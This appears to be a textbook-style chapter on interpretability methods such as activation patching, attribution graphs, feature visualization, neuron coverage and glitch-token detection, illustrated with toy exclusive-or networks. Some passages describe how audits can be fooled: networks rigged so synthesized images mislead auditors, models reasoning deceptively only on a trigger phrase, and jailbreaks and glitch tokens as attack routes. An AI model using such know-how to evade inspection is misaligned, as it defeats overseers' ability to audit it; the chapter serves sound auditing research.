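Patching a language model works as it does in Network A, but the investigator has more to decide. Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The investigator needs a second prompt to take activations from. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" keeps the grammar and the question the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from the city. An unrelated sentence would change the grammar, the question and the city all at once. "Houston" is also in Texas, so a patch that carried over the model's representation of the state would not change the answer. Network A has an extreme case of this problem, because its hidden activations are identical for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no patch of the hidden layer from one run to the other can have any effect.

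The investigator also has to choose how to measure the effect. The probability of "Austin" hardly changes when the model is confident. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" are the only plausible answers and their scores differ by 8, the probability of "Austin" is 99.97%. A patch that cuts the difference to 4 still leaves it at 98.2%, so someone looking at the probability might dismiss a component that supplied half the difference. Measuring the difference in scores avoids this problem, but it can miss a patch that makes the model answer "Houston".

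*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Miller and colleagues, which found that common scores for circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove components.

Computation also limits patching, because every patch takes another forward pass. A model with 36 layers and a prompt of ten tokens has 360 places to patch the residual stream. With 4,096 activations at each place, patching them one at a time would take about 1.5 million runs. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch, multiplying the gradient for an activation by the size of the proposed change.

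For h2 in Network A, the slope is −2 and the change is −1, so the estimate correctly predicts a rise of 2. It fails when a change crosses the point where a ReLU switches off. At (1, 1), the output falls by 1 for each unit of increase in either input, so the estimate predicts that changing both inputs from 1 to 0 will raise the output by 2. But the output at (0, 0) is 0, because h2 switches off halfway and the slope reverses.

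### Building an attribution graph

Patching tests a prior guess about which component matters. An attribution graph maps the steps behind a single output without needing such a guess. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly each node affects the next.

Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input to a model's feedforward layers and predicts their output by way of a few features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feedforward layer and all later ones. With x for the residual stream, a for feature strengths and ŷ for the predicted output at layer n:

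a(n) = JumpReLU(E(n) · x(n))

ŷ(n) = D(1→n)·a(1) + D(2→n)·a(2) + … + D(n→n)·a(n)

JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into 0. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes both errors and the use of many features.

Substituting the transcoder for the feedforward layers produces a "replacement model", which on its own is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement built with a 10-million-feature transcoder gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded easy ones. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention pattern (the proportions in the attention mixture) and the normalization factors at their values in the original run. This "local" replacement model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt.

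With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and every term in the sum becomes an edge:

edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Network A needs no transcoder, so we can write out its graph for (1, 1) in full. Each input sends an edge of 1 to h1 and another of 1 to h2, which also has a bias of −1. The output receives an edge of 2 from h1 and one of −2 from h2, which add up to 0.

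A short prompt in a large model can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behavior. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee a match when the activations change. Suppose a transcoder approximated Network A's last step as 0.9·h1 − 1.6·h2. For (1, 1) this gives 0.2, and an error term of −0.2 corrects it to the network's answer of 0. If we then patch h2 to 0, the replacement gives 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, while the real network gives 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states the general rule that the local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because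 the error terms are computed for that input. Any mechanism found in the graph therefore has to pass a test in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was the sentence about Dallas, which the model completes correctly. It might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

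The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. Along the two-step route, which is the main one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which favor naming some capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate features that raise the score of the word "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

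The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before testing them in the original model. They first suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for "California". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This answer would not be expected if the model relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. The swap also worked with some places that are not US states, although it sometimes required a stronger intervention.

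Some of the agreement between a graph and such a test doesn't count as evidence. The researchers hold the early layers at fixed values while they intervene, so the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how they built the graph. Effects further along the chain might not appear, and the final answer might not change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's actual output, such as the answer "Sacramento".

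Tests of a trace of addition gave less clear results. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the total, which combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for the 6 of 36 changed the answer to 98, and suppressing those for the 9 of 59 changed it to 91. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 1, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the number, but it didn't predict the new digit.

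### Success rates and labor

The published traces are the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of them. They could not tell whether the model planned the other half differently or the transcoder had missed the features.

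When the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take one person six months to a year, and about 750 of them would yield no satisfying explanation. The transcoder also has to be trained first, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one.

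Outsiders can now do this work on models with published weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs and a website for exploring them. Researchers have since extended the method, though mostly on small models and short prompts. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used graphs from a 2-billion-parameter model to predict whether code written by the model was correct. It skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced a 4-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

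Automating that last step has saved the most labor so far. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records how much each input token contributed to the activation of each neuron in a graph, and how much that neuron contributed to each candidate output. The program groups neurons with similar records, and a language model writes a label for each group. Another model then predicts the records from the label alone, and the label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real records.

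The researchers tested this on questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B and recovered the steps that people had already traced by hand. Automatic labels describing what activates a group of neurons scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for human labels. For labels describing a group's effect on the output, the scores were 0.81 for automatic labels and 0.65 for human ones. The program also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could change the model's behavior by adjusting those groups.

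The researchers still choose the number of groups. A high score means that a label describes its group well, but the graph may still omit something that mattered. Automation therefore does more to reduce the hours spent on each prompt than to help with the three in four prompts that gave no satisfying insight.

### How traces go wrong

Other components can compensate for one that an investigator removes. Suppose we add a backup unit to Network A, after the hidden layer:

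r = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·r

On every input r is 0, so the network still computes exclusive or. But for (1, 1), setting h2 to 0 makes r equal to ReLU(2 − 0 − 1) = 1, and the output is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, the same as before. An auditor would conclude that h2 does nothing, although without the intervention h2 alone lowers the output from 2 to 0. Ameisen and colleagues warn that initially inactive components could dampen an intervention in this way. Their graphs would not reveal such a backup in advance, because by default they include only active features.

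Inactive features can matter even without an intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently answers a question it should have declined, an investigator has to explain why the "unable to answer" features were not active. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

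The replacement model's errors obscure another part of the computation. An error node in a graph affects other nodes, but it has no incoming edges and can't be interpreted. For the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, the normalized reconstruction error was about 22%. The errors are worst on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an overseer cares about. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

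Attention is a larger gap, because the method freezes it instead of explaining it. Consider a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this gap makes their graphs essentially useless. Researchers have since worked on tracing attention as well, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites some of their papers.

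Finally, a patch can put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. The first patch of Network A combined h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, but h2 is always 1 when the inputs add up to 2. The patch correctly showed that h2 subtracts from the sum, but it also produced an output of 2, which no input produces in the unpatched network.

Experiments on language models often go further from normal operation. Setting a feature to 0 frequently has too little effect, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which it could never otherwise reach. In one case, they needed a factor of −5 to see a change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that weaker interventions fail because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That may be right, but stronger interventions are also more likely to cause side effects unrelated to how the model normally works.

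The replacement model's predictions also become less reliable the more layers a disturbance passes through. One layer after a disturbance, its direction of change was fairly close to the original model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancy grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore most trustworthy for short chains of influence, but people often want explanations that span the whole model. A handful of successful interventions is also not enough to test more broadly whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

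### What one path leaves out

Even a perfect trace covers a single input. For (1, 1), both hidden units of Network A are active, and the steps reduce to a simple formula:

y = (x1 + x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

This is right for every input whose numbers add up to 1 or more, but for (0, 0) it gives 2, while the network gives 0. Someone who traced only (1, 0) would find h2 at 0, leave it out of the graph, and wrongly conclude that the network adds its inputs.

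In a language model, an investigator can't easily tell how widely a traced mechanism applies. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. The Dallas trace therefore shows that the model can reach a capital by way of a state, but not that it does so for every city or every phrasing of the question.

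The researchers tried to use the weights between features to describe connections that hold across all prompts. This worked for two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems. Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections linked features that are never active together, and most of the rest were hard to interpret.

An auditor therefore learns much more from a worrying trace than from a reassuring one. If a graph shows deceptive reasoning behind one answer, and an intervention confirms it, the auditor has found a real problem. A graph that shows no deceptive reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model may reason deceptively only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Lindsey and colleagues write that when their method finds no problems, this should only modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

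## Probing hidden layers with extreme inputs

An auditor often can't tell from ordinary inputs which of several procedures a network follows. Networks A and B, the two small exclusive-or networks, give the same output on all four inputs made of 0s and 1s, and along the edges of the square those inputs form. An auditor can tell them apart with an extreme input, chosen to drive a hidden unit or layer to an unusual value or to lie outside the training range. The table shows both networks as x1 goes from −2 to 10 while x2 stays at 0.

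| x1 | h1, h2 | Output of A | g1, g2 | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10, 9 | −8 | 10, 0 | 10 |

The outputs match between 0 and 1 and differ on either side. They also differ in the middle of the square, where (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 in Network A and 0 in Network B. That input isn't large, but it lies in a gap between the training examples. With s for the sum of the inputs, the full descriptions are:

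Network A: y = 0 if s ≤ 0; y = s if 0 < s ≤ 1; y = 2 − s if s > 1

Network B: y = |x1 − x2|

Plotted against the sum, Network A's output rises to a peak, then falls and keeps falling below zero. "Exclusive or" correctly described both networks, but only on the inputs that anyone had tried. Neither network is making a mistake at (10, 0), because the training data don't specify an answer there.

In a large network, nobody can guess the revealing inputs by looking at the weights, so investigators have developed ways to search for them.

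### Collecting the inputs that most excite a unit

The simplest search is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by the activation of one unit, and examine those that activate it most. The results can mislead if the collection is too narrow. In Network A, h2 measures how far the sum of the two inputs exceeds 1, but a search over only the four original inputs would rank (1, 1) highest and suggest that h2 detects when both inputs are on. The table above shows that h2 reaches 9 for (10, 0), where only one input is on.

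The same thing happens in real language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that represents each sentence with 768 activations in its last layer. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events, and those from the novels had characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who used only one source would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

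To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for directions picked at random, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, so a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

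Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ones at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the cluster at the far end differs from source to source. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, because some annotators found far more than others did.

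Looking at a neuron's whole range of activations gives a more reliable picture than looking only at its highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single source of text, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four sources. A steady trend in all four would almost never arise by chance, so some neurons do track something general, but most of the trends were specific to particular sources.

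*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying only neurons that predict one particular next token and by drawing top examples from a varied collection of text. Each set of examples came from at least two parts of the collection, though the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still activate most strongly on one kind of text. Labels for sparse autoencoder features can be wrong in the same way, because they are also based on top examples.

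### Synthesizing an input

A collection contains only inputs that somebody has gathered. Activation maximization instead builds an input for the unit under study. It uses gradients much as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. With a(x) for the unit's activation on input x and η for the step size, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update as:

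x* = the x that makes a(x) largest

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

For h2 in Network A, the gradient is (1, 1) wherever the unit is active. Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 1, the search moves to (2, 2), then (3, 3), and never stops. Starting from (0, 0), where h2 is off, the search never moves because the gradient is 0. In larger networks, a search can also stop at an input that is better than its neighbors but far from the best.

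A search that runs off to infinity isn't much use, and a search over images can end in a high-scoring pattern that nobody can recognize. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called a regularization term:

x* = the x that makes a(x) − λ·R(x) largest

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses total variation for R, which is large when neighboring pixels differ sharply, so the search favors smoother images. For the small networks, R can be x1² + x2². With λ at 0.1, the search ends at (5, 5) for h2 and at (5, −5) for g1 in Network B. The directions show that h2 increases with both inputs, while g1 increases with the first and decreases with the second. The distance from the origin isn't informative because it depends on the penalty. With λ at 0.25, the two answers are (2, 2) and (2, −2).

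*Feature Visualization* (2017) popularized the method with striking images for the units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Later work has tried to make such images easier to understand. *VITAL* (2025), for example, does this by aligning distributions. But a more natural-looking image isn't necessarily more faithful to the unit, since its natural look may come from the penalty.

### How a synthesized image can mislead

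Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make these images show anything. They took an image classifier with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They added a detector that gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthesized image, and wired the three together. In simplified form, with a large constant k:

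p = ReLU(donut − k·detector)

q = ReLU(feather − k·(1 − detector))

new unit = p + q

The detector turns p off when the input is a photograph, so the new unit responds to feathers, and turns q off during activation maximization, so the search produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The detector can easily distinguish the two kinds of input because the search starts from random noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph.

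Their other method needs no detector. Synthesized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units with a bias so negative that no photograph activates them. The images synthesized for all 512 units in one layer of a second classifier were then nearly identical, with no change in accuracy. The researchers don't know whether a company would ever do this to deceive an auditor. An auditor with the weights could in principle find the extra units, but would have to do more than look at the images.

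Unaltered networks have a milder form of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues synthesized an image for each class of an ordinary classifier and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as similar to those for the class's synthesized image as to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity to the synthesized image rose only in the last third. A synthesized cat image and a photograph of a cat thus both activate the "cat" unit, but the network processes them differently in most of its layers. The experiment covered the final units of one older classifier, so hidden units in newer networks may behave differently.

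They also proved that knowing where a function is largest and smallest guarantees almost nothing about its values elsewhere. For example, if both inputs must stay between 0 and 1, a search could find a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) for either network A or network B. Yet at (0.5, 0.5), one network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no other method based on the maximum and minimum can guarantee a smaller error. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions known to be always increasing. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the images are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

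### Borrowing coverage from software testing

Studying one unit at a time is slow, and software engineers have a way to judge whether a whole set of tests is thorough. They measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, because a bug can't show up in a line that never runs. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, since almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage:

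coverage = (units that exceed a threshold on at least one test) / (all units)

A standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks that classify handwritten digits. DeepXplore also generated inputs for which networks trained for the same task give different outputs, as Networks A and B do at (0.5, 0.5).

*DeepGauge* (2018) proposed finer measures. One divides each unit's normal range into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Another counts how many of the regions below and above each unit's normal range the tests reach, and a third counts only the regions above. A test set that scores well on all three has driven the units to values across their normal ranges and outside them.

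Tests with full coverage can still fail to distinguish two procedures. With a threshold of 0, the single input (1, 1) gives Network A full neuron coverage. On the four original inputs, h1 ranges from 0 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1. If we divide each range into four sections, those inputs reach five of the eight sections, and adding (0.5, 0), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.6) reaches the rest. But Network B gives the same output as Network A on all seven inputs, because they lie on the edges of the square. The input (10, 0) pushes both of Network A's hidden units above their normal range, and the two networks give different outputs for it.

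In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether coverage predicts faults in practice. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, using two standard methods for making adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors) and adding a term that rewarded higher coverage. They then checked whether coverage correlated with three desirable properties across 64 combinations of network, method and threshold.

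| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced mix of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The more weight the search gave to coverage, the fewer errors it found. On average, 65% of the altered images caused errors when coverage had no weight and 35% when it had the most. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, not that coverage is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that earlier results looked better because the errors probably came from the deliberate search for adversarial examples, not from the high coverage that accompanied it.

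Critics of coverage have also relied heavily on adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that a test set of only unusual cases may find many faults while covering little of what the network normally does. They prefer to judge coverage by whether it helps find realistic faults, such as programming mistakes planted in the training code.

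They also found a defect in Neural Coverage, a leading newer measure that uses the spread of activations instead of a threshold. If a unit has activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the test set has grown. The designers' solution was to ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

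Coverage measures have worked no better on language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of them on transformers. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise did, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced about 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. The measures were better at ranking test sets by diversity, with correct rankings in 26 of 33 cases by one standard and 30 of 33 by another. An auditor can therefore use coverage to spot a repetitive test set, but high coverage is no reason to believe that few faults remain.

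### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

In language models, investigators have had more success with a kind of extreme input that they can find partly by examining the model's weights. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers usually build it from a different, smaller body of text than the one they train the model on. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the training text, it gets its own token and the model learns almost nothing about it. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models produce bizarre output. Glitch tokens are extreme because they give the first layer a list of numbers that it has hardly ever had to process, not because of their size, and they can look quite ordinary.

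Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out how to find them automatically. Many training procedures shrink all the weights slightly at every step, a practice known as weight decay. The embedding of a token that appears in the text also receives corrections, but that of an absent token just shrinks towards zero. In most models, the length of the embedding is therefore enough to pick out suspicious tokens. Some models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, which makes length less reliable. For these, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, u, and measured how closely each token's embedding e points in the same direction:

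distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

They took the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and tried to get the model to repeat them. A token counted as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. The table shows some of their results for 24 models.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
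| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary failed. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's explains more of the variation than vocabulary size does. Command R+ and Gemma 2B had different results even though their vocabularies are nearly the same size. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has about three times as many confirmed failures as GPT-2. One of them is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT-2 can handle. Pythia's tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, and only 14 tokens failed.

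Land and Bartolo could check their shortcut on OLMo because its training data is public. The length of a token's embedding closely followed how often the token had appeared in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious, about 2% of the eligible tokens, had already confirmed 175 of those 191, or about 92%.

The findings also applied to closed models. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some open models share them, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of suspect tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed to handle many of these tokens. An auditor with only black-box access can therefore benefit from someone else's access to a related model.

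Later models have the same problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tasks for 22,026 tokens (17.17%), and the recent Qwen3.8-27B did for 29,451 (11.86%). These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model may miscount the letters of a token it otherwise understands. Some of the failures would still matter to a user. When asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts, but when a space was added after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons.

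Tang and colleagues repaired most of the failures without changing the model. For each faulty token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same text and substituted the combination that worked best. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens and broke no normal ones. The repair also helps locate the fault, because if a model can answer once the same text is split into different tokens, it already contained the needed information and only the token was faulty.

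Tang and colleagues tried a simpler repair, deleting the rules that produce faulty tokens, but the total number of failures went up. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, so removing "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", a normal token.

Other researchers looked for the causes inside the model and in the tokenizer. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later detectors. GlitchProber relies on the finding that glitch tokens noticeably change attention patterns and the activity of middle layers. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which is similar to activation maximization but searches over tokens instead of images. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer under-trained tokens when the last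 tenth of the vocabulary is multi-word tokens rather than more word fragments.

Embeddings can also hint at what a model was trained on. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the weights of an OpenAI open model to argue that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. A reader of the article objects that many things affect an embedding's length, so length can't settle the matter without further experiments. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found ethically concerning groups of words in the output weights of a small Qwen model. It attributes them to text that was too common in training, whereas glitch tokens come from text that was too rare.

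Strange output can come from common words as well as strange tokens. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the words "see the below" followed by a dash made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produce text that seemed to belong to somebody else's conversation. The poster guesses that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt.

### When an extreme response applies to normal behavior

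The response to an extreme input is informative about ordinary inputs if the network handles both in the same way. A ReLU network does this when both inputs activate the same hidden units. Each combination of active and inactive units gives one simple formula, which holds for every input that produces that combination. Both of Network A's hidden units are active for (10, 0) and (1, 1), so the formula 2 − x1 − x2 applies to both, giving −8 and 0 respectively. A formula that an auditor learns at (10, 0) therefore also holds at (1, 1).

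Now suppose that someone adds a third hidden unit to Network A:

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·ReLU(x1 − 5)

The output is unchanged for inputs with x1 up to 5, but (10, 0) now gives 42 instead of −8. An auditor who tried only that input might conclude that the network's output rises steeply with x1, which is false for every ordinary input. Sweeping x1 upwards from 1 would prevent this mistake. The output falls by 1 for each unit of x1 until x1 reaches 5, then rises by 9 per unit. This change in slope shows where a different mechanism takes over.

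Large networks have so many combinations of active units that an extreme input is unlikely to match an ordinary one exactly. An auditor can still compare their activations layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did, and give less weight to extreme inputs whose activations differ from those of ordinary inputs. Similar activations don't prove that the mechanism is the same, but very different ones are a good reason to doubt it.

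A response to an extreme input can matter even if it doesn't carry over to ordinary inputs, because attackers choose their own inputs and AI agents read web pages and files that nobody has checked. If the added unit controlled a safeguard, its effect at x1 = 10 would be a serious fault even though no ordinary user would ever trigger it. Glitch tokens are a fault of this kind, since they can appear in a product name or a database field.

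An auditor interested in normal behavior can use the response to an extreme input to predict the response to an ordinary one. If Network A adds its inputs and Network B compares them, as (10, 0) suggests, then (0.6, 0.6) should give 0.8 in Network A and 0 in Network B. The auditor can check this with one forward pass through each network.

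## Checking whether an explanation is right

An explanation of a network can be detailed, plausible and wrong. To find out, an assessor can ask five questions, preferably in this order, because the later ones usually take more work:

1. Does the explanation predict the network's outputs on new inputs?
2. Does the behavior disappear when the assessor removes the parts that the explanation names?
3. Can those parts produce the behavior by themselves?
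4. Does the method behind the explanation find equally good ones in a random network?
5. Does the method beat a simpler one on a practical task?

Questions 1 to 3 test a single explanation, and questions 4 and 5 test the method that produced it. A method that does badly on questions 4 and 5 may still have found a correct explanation in a particular case, but its usual scores are not evidence that it did.

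### Predicting outputs on new inputs

The assessor should make the predictions using only the explanation, and write them down before running the network. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner give three signs that someone has grasped a phenomenon: they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and control it. They add that this grasp comes in degrees, so recording how often the predictions are right is more useful than giving a pass or a fail.

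*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation of how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the paper, the model finds all the names so far, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. This explanation predicts which name the model will favor, and on 100,000 sentences of this type, the model preferred the predicted name 99.3% of the time.

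A simpler procedure, naming someone other than the last person mentioned, would give the same answers on all those sentences. The assessor therefore needs inputs for which the two procedures give different results. One such input is "Mary and John went to the store, Mary paid, and John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the first procedure leaves no name to output, while the simpler one gives "Mary".

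An explanation can also predict a network's outputs correctly but get the internal steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer. For example, a description of Network B is behaviorally faithful to Network A on the four original exclusive-or inputs, but the two networks have different hidden-layer activations. The assessor has to intervene inside the network to test the steps.

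### Removing the named parts

The assessor removes a part of a network by replacing its activation with another number, and the choice of number affects the result. In Network A, setting h2 to 0 leaves the output correct for three of the four inputs. Setting it to its average over all four inputs, 0.25, gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, none of which is correct.

Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, since zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on a part's usual activation. They instead replaced the activations with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The averages still contained the information that a name appeared at a certain position, but not which name.

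A behavior can survive the removal of the part said to produce it, even when the explanation is right. GPT-2 has attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so, much like the backup unit added to Network A earlier.

Ruining a behavior by removing parts can mislead too, because the behavior may depend on parts that have nothing specific to do with it. GPT-2 failed at the task when Wang and colleagues removed all its feedforward layers after the first, although they gave those layers no particular role in their explanation. An assessor should check whether removing the named parts also ruins unrelated behavior. If it does, the parts may do something general, such as keeping the text grammatical.

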